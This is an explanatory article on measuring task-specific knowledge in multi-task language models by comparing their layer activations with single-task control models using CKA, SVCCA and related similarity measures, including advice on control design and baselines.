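# Using representation similarity with single-task models to measure task-specific knowledge in multi-task networks

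## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Researchers compare a multi-task neural network with single-task models to find out where in the network the knowledge for each task sits. For example, a researcher might train one language model both to translate English into French and to decide whether a film review is favourable. She then trains two more models of the same design, one on the translation data only and one on the reviews only. To look for translation knowledge in the two-task model, she runs the same English sentences through it and the translation-only model, and measures how similarly the two models arrange those sentences internally at each layer. A close match counts as evidence that the two-task model holds, at that layer, what the translation-only model learned. She does the same for reviews with the review-only model.

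Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced this procedure in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis* to study text domains, such as reviews of books and reviews of electronics. They extended it to more than 60 language tasks in *Layer by Layer* (2024), calling it Model-Oriented Sub-population and Spectral Analysis, or MOSSA. A related, older method from neuroscience, representational similarity analysis (RSA), describes a brain region or a computational model by a table of distances between the response patterns that different stimuli evoke. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that researchers can use these tables to compare brains with models, and one species with another.

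The terms "experimental model" (here, the multi-task model) and "control model" come from clinical trials, but the parallel is loose. A control group usually goes without the treatment, whereas a control model is trained on part of the experimental model's data. The comparison also yields a similarity value with no reference distribution for judging whether it is large or small.

### The procedure

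A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it outputs are its activations, one for each unit in the layer. Recording one layer's activations for *n* inputs gives a representation matrix with *n* rows and one column per unit.

Multi-task learning means training one set of weights on data from several tasks. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a written request ("Translate the following sentence into French"). LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices.

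The multi-task model $E$ is trained on data from all the tasks, and for each task $t$ a control model $C_t$ is trained on data from that task alone. In the 2024 study, $E$ and every $C_t$ started from the same checkpoint, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

Next, $E$ and $C_t$ both process the same *n* inputs, all from task $t$. They need the same inputs because the measures match the two matrices row by row, so row 17 from $E$ and row 17 from $C_t$ must belong to the same sentence.

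The researcher then extracts the activations at each layer. A language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so she must choose one to represent the input. Zhao and colleagues use the last token's vector because in a model like Llama 2 each token can draw only on those before it, and only the last has access to the whole instruction. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, so 500 translation prompts produce two 500-by-4,096 matrices at each layer.

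A similarity measure turns each pair of matrices into a number between 0 and 1. The 2024 study used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares these similarities between the two models. The 2022 study used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which finds directions in the two activation spaces along which the inputs' activations are strongly correlated. Plotting the scores against depth gives a layer-wise similarity profile for each task.

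Suppose three of the English sentences are "The train leaves at noon", "The bus leaves at six" and "She refused to sign the contract". If both models place the first two close together at layer 12 and the third far away, their tables of pairwise similarities look alike, which raises CKA. It doesn't matter which units carry the pattern, or whether one of the spaces is rotated or uniformly stretched. The calculation uses only the activations, not the French translations.

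Zhao and colleagues (2022) listed three decisions that the procedure leaves to the analyst: which data to train each model on, which subset of representations to compare, and which component of the network to take them from. These decisions can change the result. With their larger training sets, increasing the model's size made its last layer less similar to the specialist's when the score covered all words, but more similar when it covered only domain-specific words.

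### From a high score to a claim about knowledge

The rule for reading the scores is short. According to Zhao and colleagues, a high similarity between $E$ and $C_t$ indicates that $E$ stores the task-specific information that $C_t$ learned. They introduce it with the word "intuitively", and it is an intuition, with no proof behind it. Written out as an argument, it needs at least these premises:

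1. Training on $t$ alone taught $C_t$ the task, and what it learned affects its activations.
2. The sampled inputs are ones on which that effect appears.
3. The similarity measure responds to that effect, and other properties of the activations do not drown it out.
4. $E$'s activations would resemble $C_t$'s less if $E$ had not acquired what $C_t$ learned.

The conclusion is that, where the score is high, $E$ holds at that layer what $C_t$ learned about $t$.

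Zhao (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization*, treats the specialists as a "ground truth" for how a model should represent their data. This is a strong assumption, because a specialist may have been trained on a small dataset, but a researcher can at least test whether $C_t$ performs its task well.

The counterfactual about $E$ is harder to establish. In the 2022 study, $E$ and the control for book reviews started from identical weights, so they scored exactly 1 at every layer before training, and training could only lower that score. A high score may therefore mean that both models learned the same thing, or that neither moved far from its starting weights.

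There is some evidence that shared training tasks raise similarity. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with ResNet18 image networks that kept the training images identical and varied the overlap between the networks' tasks. CKA rose with the overlap. This supports the claim that shared tasks lead to similar activations, which is easier to establish than the converse. The inference rule uses the converse, inferring a shared task from similar activations, so the analyst must exclude other causes of the similarity.

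Multi-task training itself may be one such cause. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), some pairs of single-task models had a CKA as low as 0.48 at layer 5, while every pair of two-task models with different task combinations scored above 0.84. The two-task scores compare multi-task models with each other, so they do not test how well $E$ matches a specialist. Still, if training on several tasks pushes networks toward a common geometry, part of a high score may not reflect knowledge of any particular task.

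One safeguard is to run the English sentences through the review specialist too, as an other-task control. If $E$ resembles the review specialist as closely as it resembles the translation specialist, translation training does not explain the match.

### Three things that "task-specific knowledge" can mean

A layer has task-specific knowledge in one sense if its activations contain information that is useful for the task, so that a suitable predictor could recover the review's verdict from them. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work with a precise version of this idea:

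$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

To compute it, one first chooses a family of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest cross-entropy loss any of them can reach on the task's labels without the activations as input, and $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest any can reach with the activations as input. The result depends on the labels and on how powerful the permitted predictors are.

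"Task-specific knowledge" can also mean information that a model acquired only by training on $t$. A general language model may well separate praise from complaint before anyone has tuned it on film reviews, in which case the information is useful for the task but didn't come from training on it. To show that information came from training on $t$, a researcher needs to compare the model with its starting checkpoint, or with a model trained on everything except $t$.

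Finally, it can mean that $E$ arranges the inputs of $t$ in the same geometry as the specialist does. CKA and SVCCA measure this directly, but conclusions about usefulness or origin require a further step.

When two representations are almost identical, they are probably about equally useful for a task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about any label that is a deterministic function of the input. They then compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, fitting small maps so that one model's activations could feed another model's output stage. As representational similarity approached 1, it became practically certain that a layer could replace its counterpart and keep more than 95 per cent of the accuracy. These numbers may not carry over to Llama 2, which is a Transformer,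 because all 58 were vision models and none was a Transformer. The guarantee also holds only near 1, so a score of 0.7 is much weaker evidence that one layer could replace another.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) offers a way to interpret intermediate scores. Suppose we assign a random target value to every input, fit a regularised linear readout from each of the two layers to that target, and measure how well the two readouts agree. Linear CKA is the normalised average of that agreement over many targets, provided that the targets are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. The real labels of task $t$ are just one possible target, so two layers could agree on average and disagree about the reviews' verdicts, or the reverse. Harvey and colleagues also define the agreement for a single chosen target,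 which would be closer to what someone interested in task $t$ wants to know.

Similar geometry is even weaker evidence of where the information came from. Zhao and colleagues also use the untuned Llama 2 in place of $E$, and where it scores high, as on sentiment analysis, they conclude that pre-training already encodes the task. That conclusion makes sense if "task-specific information" means useful or specialist-like information, but not if it means information that only training on the task supplies.

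### Why a low score has two readings

Zhao and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a low score has two possible explanations. $E$ may handle the data without explicitly storing the specialist's kind of information, because it has learned something more general, or it may have been unable to store that information, for instance because it has too few parameters. They call the choice between these explanations "subjective", since it depends on whether the analyst finds $E$'s performance on that data satisfactory. They also concede that it is difficult to tell how much any one layer contributes to that performance, which is a property of the whole network, whereas each score describes a single layer.

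Both readings appear in the 2024 study. When the untuned Llama 2 scored low on translation, the researchers concluded that pre-training had not sufficiently encoded the task. When the instruction-tuned model scored low in its early layers, they concluded that those layers had become more general. Either interpretation may be right, but the scores alone do not justify treating the two cases differently.

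Almudévar and Ortega's work suggests another explanation for a low score, which is that $E$ might hold everything that matters for $t$ but the two models kept different irrelevant details, such as a sentence's topic or length. Many of their layer pairs supported the same predictions despite low representational similarity. A low score is therefore weak evidence that task information is missing.

### Why not train a classifier instead

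The established alternative is probing. A researcher freezes the network, collects a layer's activations for labelled examples, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier does well, she infers that the layer encodes the labelled property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as one of the prominent ways to analyse language models and reviews its methodological limitations.

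Zhao and colleagues preferred model comparison mainly because probes for different tasks are scored in different units. A sentiment probe is scored by accuracy, while a translation test might be scored with BLEU, which counts the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. An accuracy of 90 per cent and a BLEU score of 30 can't be compared to tell which task the layer encodes better. Comparing models with CKA gives a score from 0 to 1 for both tasks.

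Their 2022 paper gives other reasons. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that, with enough training data, a classifier trained on random embeddings often performs about as well as one trained on a pre-trained model's representations. This suggests that some of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learns. A year later, Saphra and Lopez reported that probe results stayed stable during training while the language model improved enormously.

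Even on a common scale, equal scores can reflect very different amounts of change. For example, $E$ could score 0.8 on both tasks when the starting checkpoint had already scored 0.8 against the review specialist but only 0.3 against the translation specialist. Probing uses the task's labels, so it bears directly on whether a layer's information is useful for the task, an advantage that Zhao and colleagues give up. Model comparison needs no labels after training, but it needs a separate control for every task. Because they had more than 60 controls to train, the three researchers lacked the resources to repeat the 2024 study on larger models or other model families.

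## How the single-task control models are built

An ideal control model would differ from the multi-task model only in not having been trained on the other tasks, but no training scheme achieves this. The two models also differ in how much data they were trained on or how far their weights moved, and they may share features unrelated to the task, such as their starting weights. All of these can raise or lower the similarity score.

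### Architecture and width

Zhao gives every control the same architecture as $E$. CKA can also compare networks of different widths, because two matrices with different numbers of columns still produce tables of pairwise similarities of the same size. Smaller controls would save compute for a researcher with dozens of tasks, but width itself affects the score. In their 2022 study of text domains, Zhao and colleagues widened $E$ and its book-review control together, from a tenth of the size of BERT-base (a language model with 110 million parameters) to the full size. Similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.83 at the embedding layer, where the model looks up a vector for each word, and fell from 0.61 to 0.36 at the last layer.

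At equal width, $C_t$ also has more capacity for its task than $E$ does, because $E$ has to fit every task into a network of the same size. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), a network trained on four vision tasks had a total loss 10.69 per cent worse, on average, than four single-task networks that each had the same computing budget as it did. It did 4.86 per cent better than four single-task networks that were each a quarter of that size.

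The layers of a full-size control match those of $E$ one to one, but the control may have learned the task better than $E$ had the capacity to. Adding a smaller control, with $E$'s capacity divided by the number of tasks, would help show whether this difference explains a low score.

### Starting weights

When two models start from different random weights, any similarity between them can come only from their architecture and their data. Starting both from the same pre-trained checkpoint adds similarity that a short round of fine-tuning may barely reduce.

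*Explaining the Effectiveness of Multi-Task Learning for Efficient Knowledge Extraction* (2022) fine-tuned separate models to detect different spinal conditions in written MRI reports, then compared the models using CKA. Similarity was high at every layer, even though the tasks differed. The researchers warn that the similarity may not reflect anything about the tasks, because large networks tend to converge on similar solutions and CKA changes little when models start from pre-trained weights and train for only a few epochs (passes through the data).

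Zhao and colleagues (2022) chose an arrangement between these two, in which $E$ and the controls shared random starting weights. They trained BERT from scratch because a pre-trained BERT has already seen many domains, which would have made the comparison hard to interpret. Few research groups can afford to train a model the size of Llama 2 from scratch, so the rest have to start from a checkpoint and measure how much of the similarity was already there.

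### Data and number of updates

Suppose $E$ trains on $n_s$ examples of each task $s$, and $C_t$ trains on $m$ examples, all from task $t$. To match $E$ on data for the task, the researcher must set $m = n_t$. To match it on total data, she must set

$$m = \sum_s n_s .$$

A single-task control can't match the multi-task model $E$ in both the number of examples for its task and the total number of training examples, because $E$ also trains on other tasks. For example, if $E$ trains on 10,000 translations and 10,000 reviews, a translation control with 10,000 examples has half as much training data as $E$, while one with 20,000 has twice as many translations.

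In 2022, Zhao and colleagues matched the data per domain. They trained each control on 10,000 reviews and $E$ on the same 10,000 plus 40,000 from four other domains, so $E$ received about five times as many weight updates in each epoch. The extra updates move $E$ further from the shared starting weights, which can lower the similarity score even if $E$ learned the domain just as well. Similarity also fell as they enlarged the training sets. They suggest this happened because every review added for a control adds five for $E$, so the absolute gap in training data keeps growing.

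In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park instead trained every model on the same total amount of data, 42 million rows. A model with one task went through its million rows 42 times, while a model with seven tasks went through each task's million rows only six times. The specialist therefore gets far more training on $t$ than $E$ does, and may learn refinements that $E$ had too little training on $t$ to learn.

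In the Llama 2 study, Zhao and colleagues did not match the controls to $E$ on either task data or total data. $E$ could train for up to 100,000 steps and each control for up to 10,000, with early stopping for both. A researcher with enough compute could train two controls for each of a few tasks, one matched on task data and the other on total data. If the layer-wise profile has the same shape with both controls, the data budget probably doesn't produce that shape.

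### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Researchers who start from a checkpoint must also choose between updating all the weights and using LoRA. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares the two in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards instead of example answers. LoRA changed the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning, and it left the embedding and output layers identical to the starting model's because its adapters didn't cover them. If both $E$ and $C_t$ use LoRA in this way, their similarity at the embedding layer will be 1 regardless of what they have learned.

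LoRA also changes the activations less than full fine-tuning does. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that in layers 9 to 11, fully fine-tuned models had clearly lower CKA with the original pre-trained model than LoRA models did, while at layer 0 both remained very similar to it. Two LoRA models from the same checkpoint are likely to score higher with each other than two fully fine-tuned ones simply because both have stayed closer to that checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA for $E$ and all the controls in the Llama 2 study, and they acknowledge that it may not produce the full range of changes that full fine-tuning would.

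Using full fine-tuning for $E$ and LoRA for the controls would be worse, because the score would partly measure the difference between the two methods. The size of that difference depends on the model. *RandLoRA* (2025) reports that the CKA between LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of two vision models fell in the deeper layers for CLIP but not for DINOv2.

A researcher who cannot avoid mixing methods can measure the effect with a design like that of *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026). For each protein model and task, the paper compares each pair among the pre-trained model, a fully fine-tuned version and a version tuned with QLoRA (LoRA with the frozen weights stored at lower precision), using three random seeds.

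### Token position and layer pairing

The Llama 2 study uses the last token's activations. If all the prompts for a task follow one template, that token may be the same punctuation mark every time. The rows of the matrix then differ only in what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. In the first few layers, attention may have brought in very little, so a score there can depend on small differences.

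To get a representation of a city rather than a whole question, Park gave each model the name of a task followed by the city's identification number, then joined the activations at the number's last digit to those at the punctuation mark after it. Single-task models saw the name of their own task, and multi-task models saw the name of the first task in their combination. Each row represented the same city in every model, even though the text differed slightly. The difference in text could have made two models look less alike than they were, but Park found that the choice of task name had a negligible effect on the city representations.

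Most comparisons pair layers by number, such as layer 10 of $E$ with layer 10 of $C_t$. But multi-task training might delay a computation, so that $E$ reaches at layer 12 the geometry that $C_t$ has at layer 10. Pairing by number would then give a low score at layer 10, but comparing every layer of $E$ with every layer of $C_t$ would reveal the shift. For Llama 2 7B, this requires 1,024 scores per task instead of 32, but no further training.

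### Checking that a control can do its task

In one of Park's seven tasks, the model must decide whether the line segment between two cities crosses the segment between two others. When a model was trained only on this task, its accuracy stayed close to chance, and a linear readout couldn't recover the cities' coordinates from its activations. Its CKA with the other single-task models was close to zero. Yet models learned the task when Park paired it with any other task. Park tentatively suggests that the model learns where the cities are from the other task and can then use this for the crossing task.

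If a researcher compared one of these successful two-task models with the failed crossing control, the score would very likely be close to zero. By the usual rule, she would conclude that the model had learned nothing about crossings, even though it answers questions about them correctly. There may be no competent single-task control for a task like this.

When the models share a checkpoint, a weak control can instead produce a high score, because a control that learned almost nothing will still resemble the checkpoint, and $E$ may resemble it as well. The Llama 2 study includes at least one weak control. On WSC273, a test of which of two candidates a pronoun refers to, the specialist was right 47.24 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while $E$ scored 55.78 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that $E$'s middle layers were highly similar to all the control models. For WSC273,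 this similarity can't be evidence that $E$ stores what the specialist learned about pronouns, since there is no sign that the specialist learned anything about them.

A control with good accuracy may also have learned little from fine-tuning, if the checkpoint could already do the task. The specialist for IMDB film reviews scored 74.54 per cent, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the untuned Llama 2's score on the same reviews, so it is unclear how much of the specialist's accuracy came from fine-tuning. A proper check would compare the accuracy of the checkpoint, $C_t$ and $E$ on the same test set. It also helps to know when $E$ falls far behind its specialist. On CB, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, $E$ scored 49.59 per cent and the specialist 83.17. Even a very high similarity on CB would not explain most of the specialist's advantage.

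### How much single-task models differ from one another

Controls that perform their task well can still be poor reference points if training on the same task can lead to very different representations. Park's study is useful here because all its tasks depend on one underlying map. The training data covered 5,075 real cities, each identified by a random number, and included no coordinates. Each row contained a question about some of the cities and its answer, for example that the distance between cities 865 and 4879 is 769. The other tasks concerned angles, triangle areas, perimeters, compass directions, crossings, and whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others. Park trained six-layer Transformers with 128 units per layer from scratch, using three random seeds.

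Excluding the failed crossing model, single-task CKA fell as low as 0.48, and the distance task produced the most unusual representations. Models trained on the same task with different seeds also varied substantially.

Two-task models trained on different task combinations all had a CKA above 0.84 with one another, and those trained on the same combination with different seeds had at least 0.89. Some of the different combinations share a task, which might explain part of their similarity, so Park also averaged CKA over models with no task in common. This average rose clearly from one task to two and levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Differences between seeds also shrank as Park added tasks.

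Poor performance doesn't explain the single-task models' low similarity scores. Apart from the crossing model, these models were accurate, and a linear readout could recover the cities' coordinates from their activations. Every model trained on 42 million rows, so the amount of training doesn't explain the convergence either, although a two-task model saw twice as many distinct rows as a single-task one.

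These results weaken the case for treating a specialist as a "ground truth". Two models can both encode the cities' locations and still have a CKA of 0.48. If several representations work for one task and fewer work for many, as Park's results suggest, $E$ may depart from its specialist's geometry because it has learned the other tasks. Any score for $E$ and $C_t$ therefore needs comparing with the score for two specialists in the same task. For translation, a score of 0.6 is low if two specialists score 0.95 with each other, but if they score only 0.6, $E$ is as close to a translation specialist as another specialist would be.

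Another of Park's experiments is more favourable to single-task references. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks, fine-tuned it on one task's questions about 100 invented cities, and tested whether it could use those cities in the other tasks. Fine-tuning on angles helped with all the other tasks, while fine-tuning on distances helped with none. How much fine-tuning on one task improved another correlated with the CKA between the two tasks' single-task models. So single-task models carried some information about how the multi-task model would behave, though the correlation was noisy and Park doesn't claim it is causal.

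These results come from small models trained from scratch on synthetic data. Specialists fine-tuned from one checkpoint will probably differ much less, so 0.48 is not a benchmark for scores from Llama 2.

### Further reference models

The starting checkpoint, such as the untuned Llama 2, shows how much of the similarity existed before any training on the tasks. A second copy of $C_t$, trained with another random seed, gives a practical ceiling for $E$'s score, since even two specialists trained on the same data rarely score 1. $E$ can still exceed this ceiling if the comparison is uneven. In the 2022 design, for example, $E$ and $C_t$ shared their random starting weights, so a second control that started from different weights would lack an advantage that $E$ had. It would need to start from the shared weights too and differ only in something like the order of its training examples.

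Untrained networks show what the architecture produces by itself. Zhao and colleagues noticed that similarity between $E$ and its book-review control fell steadily with depth, so they compared ten BERT models with random weights, in all 45 pairings. Similarity between the untrained networks was on average 0.139 lower in the last layer than in the first, compared with a drop of 0.428 between $E$ and the control. A decline about a third as large can therefore occur without any learning, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because $E$ and its control started from the same weights. Shuffling the inputs of one model gives another baseline, which shows how high a score can be when the rows don't correspond.

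Researchers can also train a multi-task model on every task except $t$. If it resembles $C_t$ as closely as $E$ does, training on $t$ isn't what makes $E$ similar to the specialist. The Llama 2 study comes close to this. Zhao and colleagues kept seven tasks out of the training mixture but still trained specialists for them. In the middle and higher layers, the instruction-tuned model matched and then overtook the untuned Llama 2 in its similarity to those specialists, so training on other tasks had brought it closer to specialists in tasks it wasn't trained on.

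It still performed these tasks much worse than the specialists did. It scored 34.85 per cent against their 70.91 on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and 4.43 against 35.50 on mathematics questions. At least part of the rise in similarity must therefore come from general effects of instruction tuning. The size of that part is uncertain because no second model had also trained on the seven tasks.

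Training an extra multi-task model for every task takes a lot of compute. Other-task controls need no extra training, because a researcher with a single-task model for each task already has them.

*SE-Merging* (2025) compares a merged model, made by combining the weight changes of separately fine-tuned models, with each of those fine-tuned models. For each input, it ranks the fine-tuned models by the distance between their activations and the merged model's. It reports that the closest was the model fine-tuned on the input's own task. This is stronger evidence of task-specific knowledge than high similarity to that model alone, because it rules out the merged model being equally similar to all the others. But a merged model is built from the fine-tuned models' weight changes, so a model trained on all the tasks together may not show the same pattern.

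### The task-specific contrast

The comparison with other-task controls can be written as a single number, which may be called the task-specific contrast:

$$\Delta_t = \text{sim}(E, C_t) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{sim}(E, C_s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of other tasks, and sim is the similarity score at a given layer, such as CKA. Every score uses the inputs of task $t$. An invented example for translation shows how it works:

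| Models compared on the English sentences | Invented score |
|---|---|
| $E$ and the translation control | 0.92 |
| $E$ and the other-task controls, on average | 0.89 |
| $E$ and the starting checkpoint | 0.70 |
| The translation control and its second seed | 0.95 |

$E$ is almost as similar to models that never trained on translation (0.89) as it is to the translation specialist (0.92), so the contrast is only 0.92 − 0.89 = 0.03. Without this comparison, a researcher might conclude from the 0.92 and the ceiling of 0.95 that $E$ holds nearly everything the specialist learned. The score of 0.70 with the checkpoint suggests why the contrast is so small. $E$ has moved a long way from its starting weights, and the specialists in other tasks seem to have undergone much of the same change, perhaps because all of them learned to follow written requests.

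$E$ may know a fair amount about translation even with a contrast of only 0.03. Suppose the translation control scores 0.90 with the other-task controls (also an invented figure). Its contrast, using its second seed in place of $E$, is then 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so $E$'s contrast is more than half that of a translation specialist. With differences this small, a researcher also needs several seeds of each control, because changing the seed might move the scores by 0.03.

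Controls trained on related tasks shrink the contrast even when $E$ has the knowledge being measured. If the controls include models that translate English into Spanish and German, they will probably process the English sentences much as the French specialist does. $E$ might score 0.91 with them, leaving a contrast of 0.01, and still translate into French well. It is therefore better to report related and unrelated controls separately. A large contrast with the review specialist and almost none with the Spanish one would suggest that $E$ has learned something about translation in general, or about processing English for translation, but it would not be evidence of anything specific to French.

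*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) provides evidence that single-task models have more similar representations when their tasks are related. The researchers trained 48 models, three for each of 16 mathematical properties of permutations (orderings of a list). For every pair of properties, they averaged the CKA between models with different seeds. The eight pairs they had designated as related averaged 0.1375, and the other 112 averaged 0.0903.

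To test whether chance could explain the gap, they kept the table of scores fixed, shuffled the property labels 100,000 times and recomputed the difference each time, which gave a p-value of 0.015. A similar test would suit the task-specific contrast. With 16 tasks, a researcher could score $E$ against all 16 controls on each task's inputs, then repeatedly shuffle which control belongs to which task and count how often the average contrast is at least as large as the real one.

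## How CKA and SVCCA score two sets of activations

The task-specific contrast can use CKA, SVCCA or one of several other similarity measures, which sometimes give different scores for the same pair of layers. For example, one can easily construct two layers that score 0.01 on CKA, 0 on SVCCA and 1 on plain canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the older method on which SVCCA builds. The scores differ mainly because the measures give very different weight to patterns that make up only a small part of a layer's activity.

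All the measures start from two representation matrices, $X$ for the multi-task model and $Y$ for the control. $X$ has $n$ rows and $p_1$ columns, and $Y$ has $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. For CKA and the CCA family, the researcher first subtracts each column's mean, because otherwise a unit that is strongly active for every input would make all the inputs look alike.

### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) describes the linear form of CKA as a leading choice. The calculation has three steps.

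Take the three English sentences about the train, the bus and the contract, and suppose that $E$ has two units at some layer and the control has one:

| Sentence | $E$, unit 1 | $E$, unit 2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Contract | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The first step is to compute the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives each network a Gram matrix:

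$$K = XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The train and bus sentences have a dot product of 0 in $E$ and 1 in the control, because $E$'s second unit separates them and nothing in the control does.

The second step centers each Gram matrix by computing $\bar K = HKH$ and $\bar L = HLH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. This has the same effect as subtracting the column means from $X$ and $Y$, so it changes nothing here because those means are already zero.

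Finally, multiply the two matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two matrices' lengths:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L \rangle_F}{\|\bar K\|_F \, \|\bar L\|_F} = \frac{36}{\sqrt{40}\times 6} \approx 0.95$$

The score is high because both networks set the contract sentence apart from the other two, and that is the largest difference in either matrix.

CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. It is a plain cosine and not a squared one, and *RL's Razor* (2025) writes the formula the same way. The two are easy to confuse because the numerator is also a sum of squares:

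$$\langle \bar K, \bar L \rangle_F = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. If each layer had only one unit, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two units.

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between inputs, most commonly the RBF kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs' activations, and a smaller $\sigma$ gives more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the dot product and the RBF kernel in most of their experiments. *RL's Razor* defines CKNNA, a stricter local variant that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks.

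### CCA and SVCCA

CCA compares patterns across the inputs instead of pairs of inputs. Any weighted sum of $E$'s units gives one number per sentence, and so does any weighted sum of the control's units. CCA looks for the weights $a$ and $b$ that make the two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b} \; \text{corr}(Xa, \, Yb)$$

This is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the pair of weighted sums with the next-highest correlation, where each sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, and repeats this until the narrower layer has no directions left. In practice, software computes all the correlations at once as the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of $X$ and $Y$. The mean of the correlations can serve as a similarity score.

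Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, pointed out a weakness of CCA with an imagined example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, of which 50 match layer A perfectly. The remaining 150 dimensions of B are noise, but those of C are useful. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, even though A captures all that matters in B and only part of C. The researchers' remedy was to remove the noise first:

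1. Compute the singular value decomposition of $X$, which splits the activations into principal directions. These are uncorrelated patterns across the inputs, sorted by how much variance each explains.
2. Keep the smallest number of directions that together explain 99 per cent of the variance. Do the same for $Y$.
3. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

The 2017 paper describes the 99 per cent rule in two ways. The main text applies it to variance, which is proportional to the squared singular values, but the appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. The second version keeps more of the weak directions, which can change a score from 0 to 1. Researchers who report SVCCA should say which version they used.

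Discarding weak directions is safe only if they are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that they are. They compared two networks trained to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and found that 25 of the directions picked out by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer. But those networks had only one task, and in a network trained on 60, a direction that does nothing for most tasks may still matter for one.

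### PWCCA, Procrustes distance and RSA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with a weighted mean, in a method called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). They had noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled, which suggested that the directions behind them were not needed. PWCCA gives each canonical correlation $\rho_i$ a weight proportional to

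$$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the matching weighted sum of one network's units and $x_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ in that network. Directions that account for more of the original activity count for more. In a synthetic test with a shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared part as the noise grew. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA fell in between. Because the weights come from only one of the networks, swapping the two can change the score.

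Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one of them:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of zero means the two layers are identical up to a rotation or reflection. If the researcher first scales both matrices to length 1, the nuclear norm becomes a similarity between 0 and 1, the cosine between the matrices after the best rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that Procrustes distance, unlike CKA, is a metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If $E$ is close to $C_t$ and $C_t$ is close to its second seed, $E$ can't be far from the second seed.

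RSA usually correlates the two networks' tables of dissimilarities, counting each pair of inputs once. Researchers can measure dissimilarity in several ways, such as Euclidean distance or one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation patterns, so an RSA score is not fully defined unless they name the measure.

### Which differences leave the score unchanged

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either network's activations leaves the score the same. The invariances determine which differences between $E$ and its control the measure can't register. Klabunde and colleagues list them for more than 30 measures. For the ones described here they are:

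| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | Only after normalising | No |
| RSA | Yes | Depends on the dissimilarity | Yes, with the usual choices | No |

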